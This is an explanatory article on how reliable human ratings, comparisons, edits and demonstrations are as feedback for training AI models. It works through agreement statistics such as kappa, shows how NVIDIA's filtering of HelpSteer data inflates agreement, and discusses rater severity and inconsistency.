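# How reliable are ratings, comparisons, edits and demonstrations as human feedback for AI?

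## What the four kinds of feedback are and what makes one reliable

Human feedback is any judgment or example from a person that developers use to change how an AI model behaves. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. This makes it fluent, but a fluent model does not necessarily follow instructions or avoid the many mistakes in that writing. Developers therefore train it further with feedback from people, called annotators.

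Annotators give four main kinds of feedback. They can score a response (a rating), say which of two responses is better (a comparison), correct a response (an edit), or write an answer themselves (a demonstration). People make mistakes and disagree with each other in all four. The practical question is whether one kind is more reliable than another, and if so, for which tasks and annotators.

### One request through four channels

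Suppose a user says their rent rose 20 percent last year and another 20 percent this year, and asks what the total increase is and what to write to the landlord. The total is 44 percent, because the second increase applies to the already raised rent (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). A model writes two responses. Response A gives 40 percent and a polite, well-organised letter. Response B gives 44 percent and two curt sentences for the landlord.

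In a **rating**, the annotator reads A alone and gives it a score, say 2 out of 5. The record contains the request, the response and the score, often with a written reason. *I Work in Hollywood*, a screenwriter's account of this kind of work, describes grading an assistant's response from 1 to 5 and then entering a justification. Developers use thousands of such records to fit a reward model, a separate model that predicts how good a response to a given request is. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its predictions are as close as possible to the scores people gave. A developer can't tell from the 2 alone whether the annotator objected to the arithmetic or to the letter.

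**Comparison.** The annotator reads A and B and picks one, so they must weigh correct arithmetic against a good letter. Many projects also record how strong the preference is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons that the chipmaker NVIDIA collected. Annotators used a six-point scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justified each choice in a sentence or two. Three to five people judged each pair independently.

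Comparisons also go into a reward model, but by a different route, since nobody has supplied a score to predict. In the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model gives each response a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every response would not change the probabilities, and a pair of very bad responses can produce the same comparison data as a pair of excellent ones. The NVIDIA project partly addressed this by letting annotators mark that neither response was valid and removing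 any pair that at least one annotator had marked.

Once developers have a reward model, they use it to score new responses from the chatbot, then adjust the chatbot towards responses that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It extends annotators' judgments far beyond the items they judged. If people pick A because the letter is pleasant, the reward model may give higher scores to pleasant letters in general, and the chatbot will then be rewarded for pleasantness on requests that no annotator has read.

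In an **edit**, the annotator changes 40 to 44 in response A, fixes the letter wherever it repeats the figure, and leaves the rest alone. The record keeps both versions, so it shows where the error was. There is little reporting on how widely companies use edits. The closest description is in a Guardian article that Casilli (2025) excerpts in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. The article includes "correcting mistakes" in the work of Google's thousands of raters.

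In a **demonstration**, the annotator gets only the request and writes the whole answer. This is slow. According to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering expert questions, each of which took about two hours, and OpenAI used the answers to help its models with similar questions. Each answer therefore cost roughly $200. One task was to compare laboratory methods for testing thousands of genetic variants and make a recommendation for a budget under $50,000.

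Developers usually train models on demonstrations and edits through imitation, a simpler method called supervised fine-tuning. The model receives the request, and training raises the probability it assigns to each successive word of the human's text. This method doesn't use a reward model, so when an annotator writes "40 percent" in a demonstration, the model is trained directly to produce that figure. Developers can also turn an edit into a comparison, assuming that the annotator prefers the corrected version to the original.

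### What annotators do for AI companies in 2026

Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) that OpenAI's contractors work through real ChatGPT conversations. They read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. Hundreds of people do this on Project Lily, and Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. According to an internal document cited in Cox's follow-up article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

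Much of this labour comes through intermediaries. One of them, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of more than $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Some specialists earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys $400 an hour. According to Fortune (2026), Mercor's contractors grade AI-written financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics. A rubric is a checklist of what a good response must contain, and grading against one is a form of rating.

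Other contractors supply material that comes before any feedback. On an OpenAI project called Stagecraft, 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers invent a persona from their own occupation and write prompts as if asking a colleague to do real work, according to Digital Today. The four kinds of feedback can also overlap. A Mercor listing for designers and other creative professionals includes writing a reference answer that someone then uses to grade a model's attempt, so the expert's demonstration becomes the standard for a rating.

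Companies still pay for human feedback because automatic checking covers only some tasks. A program can verify that two increases of 20 percent make 44 percent, and developers now use rule-based rewards of this kind to train models on mathematics, logic and competitive programming. No such program can check whether the letter to the landlord strikes the right tone. Wang and colleagues give the example of fiction, where creativity, pace and plot all matter but are hard to verify. They also argue that specialists' judgments must still be valuable, because the leading developers keep hiring specialists despite having the strongest models. The rates advertised in 2026 fit that argument, but they are evidence of demand rather than quality, since a company can pay $400 an hour and still get poor judgments.

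### Agreeing and being right

The reliability of a measurement is how consistent its results are when it is repeated on the same thing. Its validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. People often confuse the two, and an invented example shows how they differ.

Suppose response A, the courteous letter with the wrong total, has a true quality of 2 on a five-point scale. Five annotators skim the letter and like it, but don't check the sum. Five others notice the error when they check the sum, but disagree about how much to mark the letter down for it.

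| | Scores | Average | Error of the average | Mean gap between two annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skimmers | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.2 | +2.2 | 0.4 |
| Checkers | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.2 |

The raters who skim agree with each other three times as closely as those who check, but the skimmers are all wrong. Anyone who judged reliability by agreement alone would keep the skimmers and retrain the checkers.

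Each score is the sum of the true quality, a bias and some noise. Bias is error that leans the same way each time. Noise is error that varies from one judgment to the next. If *b* is the bias, σ² the variance of the noise and *n* the number of independent judgments, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/n.

Adding annotators shrinks only the σ²/n part. The checkers' scores have a variance of 1, so a single checker is typically off by one point and the average of a hundred by about a tenth of a point. The error with a hundred skimmers is 2.2, almost the same as with five. The formula also assumes that annotators' errors are independent. If the checkers had all discussed the response beforehand or learnt to grade from the same supervisor, their errors would be correlated and averaging would help less.

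Mercor's *What is an AI Trainer?* describes a calibration phase in which new workers complete sample tasks, and a reviewer compares the results with the project's standard and settles any discrepancies. Calibration should raise agreement almost automatically, but whether it raises validity depends on the standard. A rubric with the line "gives the total increase as 44 percent" would make annotators who skim check the figure, while a standard that mostly rewards tone would teach even careful annotators to skim. Some annotators barely have time to learn a standard. Longreads (2026) excerpts one worker's account of being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

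Except in invented examples, researchers seldom know the true quality. They can measure agreement on any task by asking several people, but they can measure validity only where there is an independent standard, such as a provable answer or a later outcome. Most evidence about human feedback therefore concerns reliability, and it can miss a bias that every annotator shares.

### Why annotators disagree

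Low agreement is no easier to interpret than high agreement, because it can have at least three causes.

Carelessness is the simplest problem. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they either choose at random or deliberately pick the worst output. Suppose that 80 percent of attentive annotators would prefer B to A. If one annotator in ten chooses at random, B's expected share falls to 77 percent (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50). If one in ten instead reverses their honest choice, it falls to 74 percent (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20). Reversed choices lower B's share twice as much as random ones, though B still wins comfortably in both cases. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference when hundreds of other people were rating too. That is probably right where several people judge each item, but where only one does, a random or reversed choice goes into the data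 with no other ratings to outvote it.

Annotators can also disagree because the question has more than one reasonable reading. The tenant who asks what to write to the landlord may want a finished letter or advice on what to put in one, and a response that serves one purpose can fail the other. The instructions to annotators are also open to interpretation. One of the guides that Cox saw defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". That definition does not settle whether Response A, which is warm but inaccurate, is worse than Response B, which is accurate but cold. OpenAI has contractors summarise the user's request before they rate anything, which could help because two people who score a response differently may have written different summaries.

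Annotators can also interpret the steps of a scale differently. In the NVIDIA data, annotators from the firm Scale AI mostly recorded clear preferences, at −2 or +2, while ratings from another supplier, Translated, clustered near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to judge more boldly, but Translated's annotators also worked on different and possibly easier prompts, so we can't separate the two explanations using this data.

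Annotators can also disagree because their values differ. Two attentive annotators may both understand that the tenant wants a finished letter, but disagree over whether an assistant should help the tenant push back hard or try to preserve good relations with the landlord. Clearer instructions can make them apply the same rule, but only by deciding the matter for them. Averaging does not help either. If half the annotators give a combative letter 5 and the other half give it 1, the average of 3 describes a mediocre letter, which neither group thinks it is. The formula above assumed that scores scatter around a single true quality, and in a case like this there may not be one.

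Carelessness is the only one of these causes that is plainly error, but all of them look the same in a column of scores. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA discarded outlying annotations, then excluded any comparison on which annotators still disagreed widely. They explain that such disagreement suggests either that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. A more careful reader could recover the right answer if annotators had missed something, but if the task was subjective, the exclusion removed an accurate record of people wanting different things.

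## How agreement between annotators is measured, and how selection inflates it

NVIDIA discards outlying annotations and drops comparisons that annotators still dispute. This raises agreement among the remaining labels, and would do so even if the annotators had labeled at random. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula the researchers used and what data they removed first.

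### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the number of items that two annotators labelled the same way, divided by the number they both labelled. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Two people who choose between two responses at random will match half the time, and chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the others. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of a task in which 95 percent of items fall into one category. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5 percent of items (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so an observed agreement of 90 percent would be slightly worse than chance.

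Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. If P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative value. P_e depends on how often each annotator uses each label. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) illustrates the calculation with an example in which two experts classified 33 recordings of babies' heart rates during labour as normal, suspicious or pathological.

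| | Expert 2: normal | Expert 2: suspicious | Expert 2: pathological | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1: normal | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Expert 1: suspicious | 0 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Expert 1: pathological | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 12 | 33 |

The experts agreed on 10 + 7 + 6 = 23 of the 33 recordings, or 69.7 percent. By chance they would have agreed on (14 × 10 + 13 × 11 + 6 × 12) / 33² = 32.6 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.697 − 0.326) / (1 − 0.326) = 0.55.

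This version treats all disagreements alike, although no recording here looked normal to one expert and pathological to the other. Weighted kappa takes the distance between labels into account. In the quadratic version, which NVIDIA uses, a disagreement counts as the square of the distance: 1 for one step, 4 for two steps, 9 for three. The formula is

κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the total of these squared distances and D_e is the total expected by chance. The experts had ten one-step disagreements, so D_o is 10. Chance would have produced 15.3 one-step disagreements, from (14 × 11 + 13 × 10 + 13 × 12 + 6 × 11) / 33, and 6.9 two-step ones, from (14 × 12 + 6 × 10) / 33. D_e is therefore 15.3 + 4 × 6.9, or about 43, and weighted kappa is 1 − 10/43 = 0.77.

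Thirty-three recordings is a small sample. When Vanbelle and colleagues added a third expert, two experts agreed 66 percent of the time on average (95 percent confidence interval: 49 to 82 percent).

Studies of human feedback use two other measures. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, any type of scale and missing labels (James 2026, *Counting on Consensus*). Kendall's W measures agreement among several people who have ranked the same items, from 0 (no common order) to 1 (identical rankings).

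### Why a five-point scale and a two-way choice give different figures

The experts' judgments can give quite different figures depending on how a researcher counts them. The last two rows below merge two of the three categories, as if the experts had answered a yes-or-no question.

| How the labels count | Agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three categories, all disagreements equal | 70% | 0.55 |
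| Three categories, quadratic weights | 70% | 0.77 |
| Normal or not | 88% | 0.74 |
| Pathological or not | 82% | 0.56 |

Percentage agreement is higher with two categories partly because there are fewer ways to disagree. If annotators use all labels equally often, chance alone gives 50 percent agreement on a two-way choice and 20 percent on a five-point scale. Agreement of 60 percent would then give a kappa of 0.2 for the choice and 0.5 for the scale. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but other differences remain. For example, only the five-point scale allows near misses, which quadratically weighted kappa penalizes only lightly.

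The items matter as well. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that quadratic kappa is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

κ_w ≈ T / (T + E),

where T is the variance of the items' true scores and E is the variance of the annotators' errors. If annotators make errors of the same size on two sets of responses, kappa will be lower for the set whose responses are more alike. So a kappa of 0.7 for ratings and 0.4 for comparisons would not show that people rate more reliably than they compare.

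### What agreement implies about accuracy

For two-way choices, there is a simple link between agreement and accuracy. Suppose that each of two annotators picks the better response with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Their agreement rate is therefore

A = p² + (1 − p)²,

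and solving for *p* gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

If annotators agree on 68 percent of pairs, the square root is 0.6 and *p* is 0.8, so an agreement rate that looks poor can come from people who are right 80 percent of the time. Agreement of 82 percent implies 90 percent accuracy, and even 52 percent implies 60 percent. For 68 percent agreement, the equation also has a second solution, in which each annotator is right only 20 percent of the time. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so we have to assume that annotators do better than chance. When each response is equally likely to be the better one, kappa equals (2p − 1)², so annotators with 80 percent accuracy have a kappa of only 0.36.

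The formula assumes that accuracy, *p*, is the same for every pair, but some pairs are obvious and others nearly tied. Suppose annotators are always right on half the pairs and right 60 percent of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 80 percent. They agree on 76 percent of pairs (the average of 100 and 52), which the formula converts to an accuracy of 86 percent. Uneven difficulty always raises the estimate, because it adds twice the variance of *p* to the agreement rate.

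Shared errors can distort the estimate more. If all the annotators prefer a fluent falsehood on a fifth of the pairs and judge the rest correctly, they agree on every pair, and the formula gives 100 percent accuracy instead of 80. James notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, which can also raise agreement without improving accuracy, as with the annotators who skimmed the landlord letter.

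Unequal skill biases the estimate the other way. If one annotator is right 95 percent of the time and the other 65 percent, they agree on 63.5 percent of pairs. The formula then gives an accuracy of 76 percent, below their true average of 80 percent. This seems a smaller problem than the other two, since almost any set of pairs varies in difficulty.

The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer. If 80 percent of people prefer a warm letter and 20 percent prefer a blunt one, two people drawn at random will agree 68 percent of the time, even though nobody has made a mistake. In that case, the 0.8 is the size of the majority.

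### How selection produces agreement

Suppose five people answer each yes-or-no question by tossing a coin. There are only two possible answers, so at least three of the five must match. A researcher who keeps the three most similar answers to each question will find 100 percent agreement and a kappa of 1, even though all the answers were random.

The same argument applies to NVIDIA's comparisons, which have more options. The scale runs from −3 to +3 without a zero, so at least three of any five labels fall on the same side, and labels on the same side are at most two points apart. If five annotators chose at random and NVIDIA kept the three closest labels, its rule of dropping pairs whose kept labels span more than two points would remove no pairs. The weighted kappa of the kept labels would be a little under 0.9.

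Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report kappa at each stage of this filtering for an earlier NVIDIA dataset, in which three to five annotators judged each pair. They first kept the three closest labels for each pair, so that −3, −1, 2 and 3, for instance, became −1, 2 and 3. They then dropped the 10 percent of pairs whose three labels were still too far apart, as in this example, where they span four points. Finally, they averaged the labels for each remaining pair and dropped the 22 percent whose average rounded to zero.

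The table compares their figures with those calculated for three annotators who choose among the six options at random. With only three labels there are no outliers to discard, so the random column shows only the effect of dropping pairs.

| | HelpSteer2-Preference | Three random annotators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted kappa, all labels | 0.489 | 0 |
| After keeping the closest labels and dropping wide spreads | 0.843 | 0.83 |
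| After dropping near-ties | 0.878 | 0.86 |
| Pairs dropped for wide spread | 10% | 72% |

NVIDIA's annotators were clearly not guessing. Their raw kappa of 0.489 is well above zero, and they lost far fewer pairs to the spread rule than random annotators would. The filtered figures can't show this, because random labels score nearly as high. Wang and colleagues take the filtered 0.878 as a sign that the data are reliable, but the raw kappa is much better evidence. They call the raw value "moderate", while a scale quoted in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* labels anything from 0.40 to 0.59 "weak". Vanbelle and colleagues advise against such labels altogether, partly because they are subjective.

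The last filter removes every pair on which the retained annotators disagree about which response is better. Three labels within two points of each other can disagree about this only if they are a mixture of −1 and 1. Such a mixture averages a third of a point above or below zero, which rounds to zero, so the filter removes the pair. In the final data, the retained annotators can therefore differ only about how much better the preferred response is.

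### The same rise in ratings

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement on ratings before and after selection. About 1,000 annotators scored responses on five attributes, each on a five-point scale. Each response had more than one annotator, an improvement on the first HelpSteer dataset, which had only one per response and so could not be used to measure agreement.

| Weighted kappa | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
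| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First annotations | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After dropping disputed responses | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The first rise, from 0.465 to 0.706, mixes real improvement with selection. NVIDIA and its supplier clarified the guidelines, for example on how to score a response to an unclear request, which could well have made ratings more consistent. But the supplier also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and the researchers kept only the three ratings that agreed most for each response. They had brought in two extra annotators whenever the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness, so the most disputed responses had the most ratings to choose from. We can't tell from the published figures how much of the rise came from clearer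 guidelines.

In the final step, the researchers dropped about 10 percent of samples because helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. Kappa then rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which tracks helpfulness closely, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. If the filter had mainly caught inattentive annotators, agreement on complexity and verbosity should have improved more. It looks like agreement on helpfulness rose because samples were selected for that agreement, though the filter could also have caught annotators who missed a factual error but were otherwise careful. Across all steps, NVIDIA and its supplier excluded about half of all annotations.

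Coherence has a low kappa throughout, but annotators may have judged it about as precisely as helpfulness. Most responses were coherent, so the standard deviation of coherence scores was only 0.65 points, against 1.27 for helpfulness. If we treat each published score as an average of three ratings, the T / (T + E) formula implies that individual ratings had a typical error of about 0.6 points on both attributes. This rough calculation suggests that kappa was lower for coherence (0.428, against 0.791 for helpfulness) mostly because the responses differed less in coherence.

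The same issue affects the figure for HelpSteer3-Preference, the dataset of about 40,000 comparisons described earlier. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890, after keeping the three closest labels for each pair and dropping pairs with widely spread labels. They list 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference alongside it, but that figure excludes pairs whose labels average to zero, while the 0.890 includes them. The HelpSteer2-Preference figure before that exclusion, 0.843, seems the fairer comparison. Preferences in the newer dataset were also more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.95 against 1.72. By the same rough calculation, the wider spread accounts for about two-thirds of the rise from 0.843 to 0.890. The rest could reflect stricter recruitment and quality control, which Wang and colleagues credit along with the filtering.

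### The case for filtering

Filtering may still improve the data, since keeping the three closest labels will usually remove the label of a lone annotator who clicked at random or missed an error that the others caught. But it will also remove minority labels that are correct or reflect a different preference. If the five labels are −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3, the filter keeps the last three and records a clear preference for the second response, even though two of the five annotators clearly preferred the first.

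In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on how often each of these happens. They obtained the individual HelpSteer2 ratings from before the filtering, and inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between their scores for the two responses. The weighted kappa of these preferences was 0.389, and annotators diverged on 24 percent of pairs, not counting those where they had at most slight preferences. The researchers then examined samples of the diverging pairs by hand and recorded why people might have disagreed, often finding several reasons for one pair.

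Errors in a response played a part in 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 disagreements and 14 percent of those in a second dataset, MultiPref. Some annotators may have missed the error, while others noticed it but thought it minor. Style was a factor more often, with length playing a part in 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases and format in 32 percent. In 22 percent, the request had more than one reasonable reading. These shares are approximate, since the researchers agreed on the causes with a kappa of only 0.58. Still, they suggest that filtering out examples on which annotators disagree removes some mistakes, but more real differences in what people want.

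In NVIDIA's own test, a reward model trained on the filtered comparisons scored 93.7 percent on a standard benchmark, against 92.3 percent for one trained with the widely spread and outlying labels left in. The benchmark marks one response in each pair as correct, so it can show the benefit of removing mistakes but not any benefit of keeping disagreements in which both sides had a point.

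## Ratings: scores given to one response at a time

To rate a response, a person reads it, recalls what a good response looks like, and turns their judgment into a number. They can make errors at each step.

### Reading the response

A rater who skims the landlord letter will miss the wrong total, however good their standards are. Attention can also fade over a session. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, looked for this in data from 908 people in the US, who each judged whether up to 50 tweets were hateful and whether they were offensive. The tweets came in random order, so their position shouldn't have affected the labels, but the fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hateful and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive. Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom, but they can't rule out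 a flaw in the randomisation, because everyone who judged a batch saw it in the same order.

Those were yes-or-no labels. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) found that scores didn't drift up or down as people rated chatbot responses to 20 prompts on a 100-point scale, although participants who read the responses as text worked faster as they went on. Sessions lasted about half an hour, and neither study followed anyone through a full working day.

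### Recalling a standard

Raters have to supply their own standard, and small things, such as the wording of the question, can shift it. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites survey research in which people answered differently depending on whether they were asked if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts.

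Another is the previous item. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, analysed scores that crowdworkers gave to machine translations on a 100-point slider. They fitted the model

score = β₀ + β₁ × (previous score) + β₂ × (quality) + noise,

where quality is the average score from at least 15 good workers. If the previous item had no influence, β₁ would be zero. It was 0.03 for the most reliable workers, which is tiny, and 0.19 for workers who failed the quality checks. Among the reliable workers it fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they had settled on a scale by then.

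Averaging workers' scores didn't remove the influence of the preceding translation, because everyone who scored a batch saw the translations in the same order. With one worker per translation, translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than translations that followed a bad one. With scores averaged over 15 workers, the gap was still 0.12. Giving each worker a different order fixes this by making the errors independent, so that averaging reduces them.

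Earlier items can also push a score in the opposite direction. An annotator quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next text a lower subjectivity score than they otherwise might have.

When a rater scores several criteria, a general impression can carry over from one to another, which psychologists call the halo effect. Someone who likes the tone of the landlord letter may also score its accuracy generously. Correlated scores do not prove a halo effect, because a model that garbles an article will probably write a summary that is both inaccurate and incoherent. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a better test: changing one attribute and checking whether scores for an unrelated attribute move. Researchers could correct 40 to 44 in the letter,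 for example, and see whether its score for tone rises.

The order of the questions also matters. *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment* (2026) cites research on consumer reviews in which people who scored specific criteria first gave overall scores that followed those criteria more closely. Overall scores tended to be higher when people gave them before scoring the criteria.

### Choosing a number

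Two people who think equally well of a response can still give it different scores. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes two rating habits that can cause this. Some raters are severe or lenient, scoring lower or higher than others regardless of quality. Raters also differ in how they use the scale, with some keeping to the middle (central tendency) and others favouring the extremes.

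They looked for both habits in a dataset from OpenAI, where 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. Most raters rarely used low scores and gave many 7s, especially for accuracy and coverage. The summaries may have been that good, or the raters may have been unable to tell the levels apart. Either way, two summaries that get a 7 look equal in the data, even if every rater would have preferred the same one.

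Researchers try to control this step through the design of the scale. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and rate the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that participants would not anchor on their earlier scores. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. They gave a question about the weather as an example of a 0 and a request for help with child trafficking as an example of a 100. Participants still had to decide for themselves what the scores in between meant.

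### Separating the rater from the response

The simplest model of these errors is

score = item quality + rater severity + noise,

where severity is negative for a harsh rater and positive for a lenient one. Suppose three raters each score three responses, and ignore noise for now.

| | Scores | Rater's mean | Scores minus the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater X | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Rater Y | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | −1, 0, 1 |
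| Rater Z | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | −1, 0, 1 |

If all three scored the same responses, X is harsh and Z is lenient. They never give a response the same score, so their percentage agreement is zero, yet they agree perfectly about which responses are better and by how much. Subtracting each rater's mean removes the differences in severity and leaves identical scores. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues more generally that raters of different severity ought to give different scores, and that each rater's consistency matters more.

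The table would look the same if the three raters were equally severe but scored different responses, with X's coming from a weak model and Z's from a strong one. Subtracting the means would then hide the fact that Z's responses were two points better than X's.

The scores alone can't show which of these is true. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore recommend three to five raters per response, with enough overlap to link all the raters. Assigning responses at random also helps, but only if each rater scores enough of them. If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of one point, a rater's mean over 25 random responses will typically miss their true severity by about 0.28 points (√(2/25)). Over four responses, it will typically miss by about 0.71 points. Correcting for severity could then easily add more error than it removes.

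A fuller version, the many-facet Rasch model, predicts the odds that a rater chooses score *k* and not the score just below it:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k.

Here θ is the quality of the response, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and ρ is the rater's severity, which is now positive for harsh raters. The threshold τ_k is how hard it is to reach score *k* from the score below. If a rater's ρ is 1 higher than another's, the harsher rater's odds of choosing the higher of two adjacent scores are lower by a factor of about 2.7. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimated separate thresholds for each rater, which lets the model capture a rater's habit of avoiding the ends of the scale.

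Applying this model to the OpenAI summaries changed the ranking of the systems. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI systems. After the correction, two systems that OpenAI had trained with human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the summaries written by people. This new order is uncertain because most raters had scored all 19 summaries of each article they judged, so severity should have affected every system about equally. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model for each system, which makes the corrected scores hard to compare across systems, and they call the results a proof of concept.

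Subtracting a rater's mean can remove real signal even when everyone scores the same items. In PluriHarms, all 100 people judged the same prompts, so a rater's high mean can't come from being given more harmful ones. It could come from a habit of choosing high numbers or from a view that most of the prompts are dangerous. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm scores. Treating this tendency as severity would remove a difference of opinion. A rater may also be harsh on some subjects and lenient on others, and *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that the usual assumption of one constant severity per rater may be unrealistic.

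Severity, taste and noise can make scores vary more than differences between responses do. Broukhim and colleagues had people rate responses to 100 PRISM prompts, with about nine raters for each response. Among raters who read the responses as text, only about 24 percent of the variation in individual scores came from differences between responses. By the T / (T + E) formula, the average of nine raters' scores has a reliability of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.76/9), or 0.74.

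### When one person scores the same thing twice

To find out how much one person's scores vary, researchers need that person to score the same thing more than once. Few feedback datasets include such repeats. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms.

They first used a small language model to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. They measured the similarity of two embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. To pair two prompts, they required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, which contains exact repeats, but accepted 0.7 in PluriHarms, which has none. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's scores for the two items were at least 15 points apart.

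| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These rates are hard to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's paired scores. But if those differences were normally distributed around zero, about 32 percent would exceed one standard deviation in either direction, however small the standard deviation was.

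The PRISM count also depends on what counts as a pair. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, so some of the others may reflect real differences in quality. An appendix lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9 percent are inconsistent. The median annotator's 56.4 percent is much closer to that rate than to the 19.9 percent listed beside it. The larger pool may include different responses to the same prompt, which a careful rater should often score differently.

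The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs, one prompt is more harmful than the other. A person who scores the more harmful prompt 20 points higher is being sensible, but still adds to the 35.7 percent.

In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. The researchers sorted the cases into four categories, drawing on decades of research into how people answer surveys.

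| Category | What the score reflects | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | No real preference | 25 | "Hello", answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
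| Genuine but unsettled preference | A real view that is still forming | 1 | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person: 63 and 85 |

The category matters because it suggests a remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues would drop or downweight non-attitudes, treat constructed preferences with caution and improve how they ask for them, and fix the task where there are artifacts. They would keep genuine preferences, even unsettled ones, as training data.

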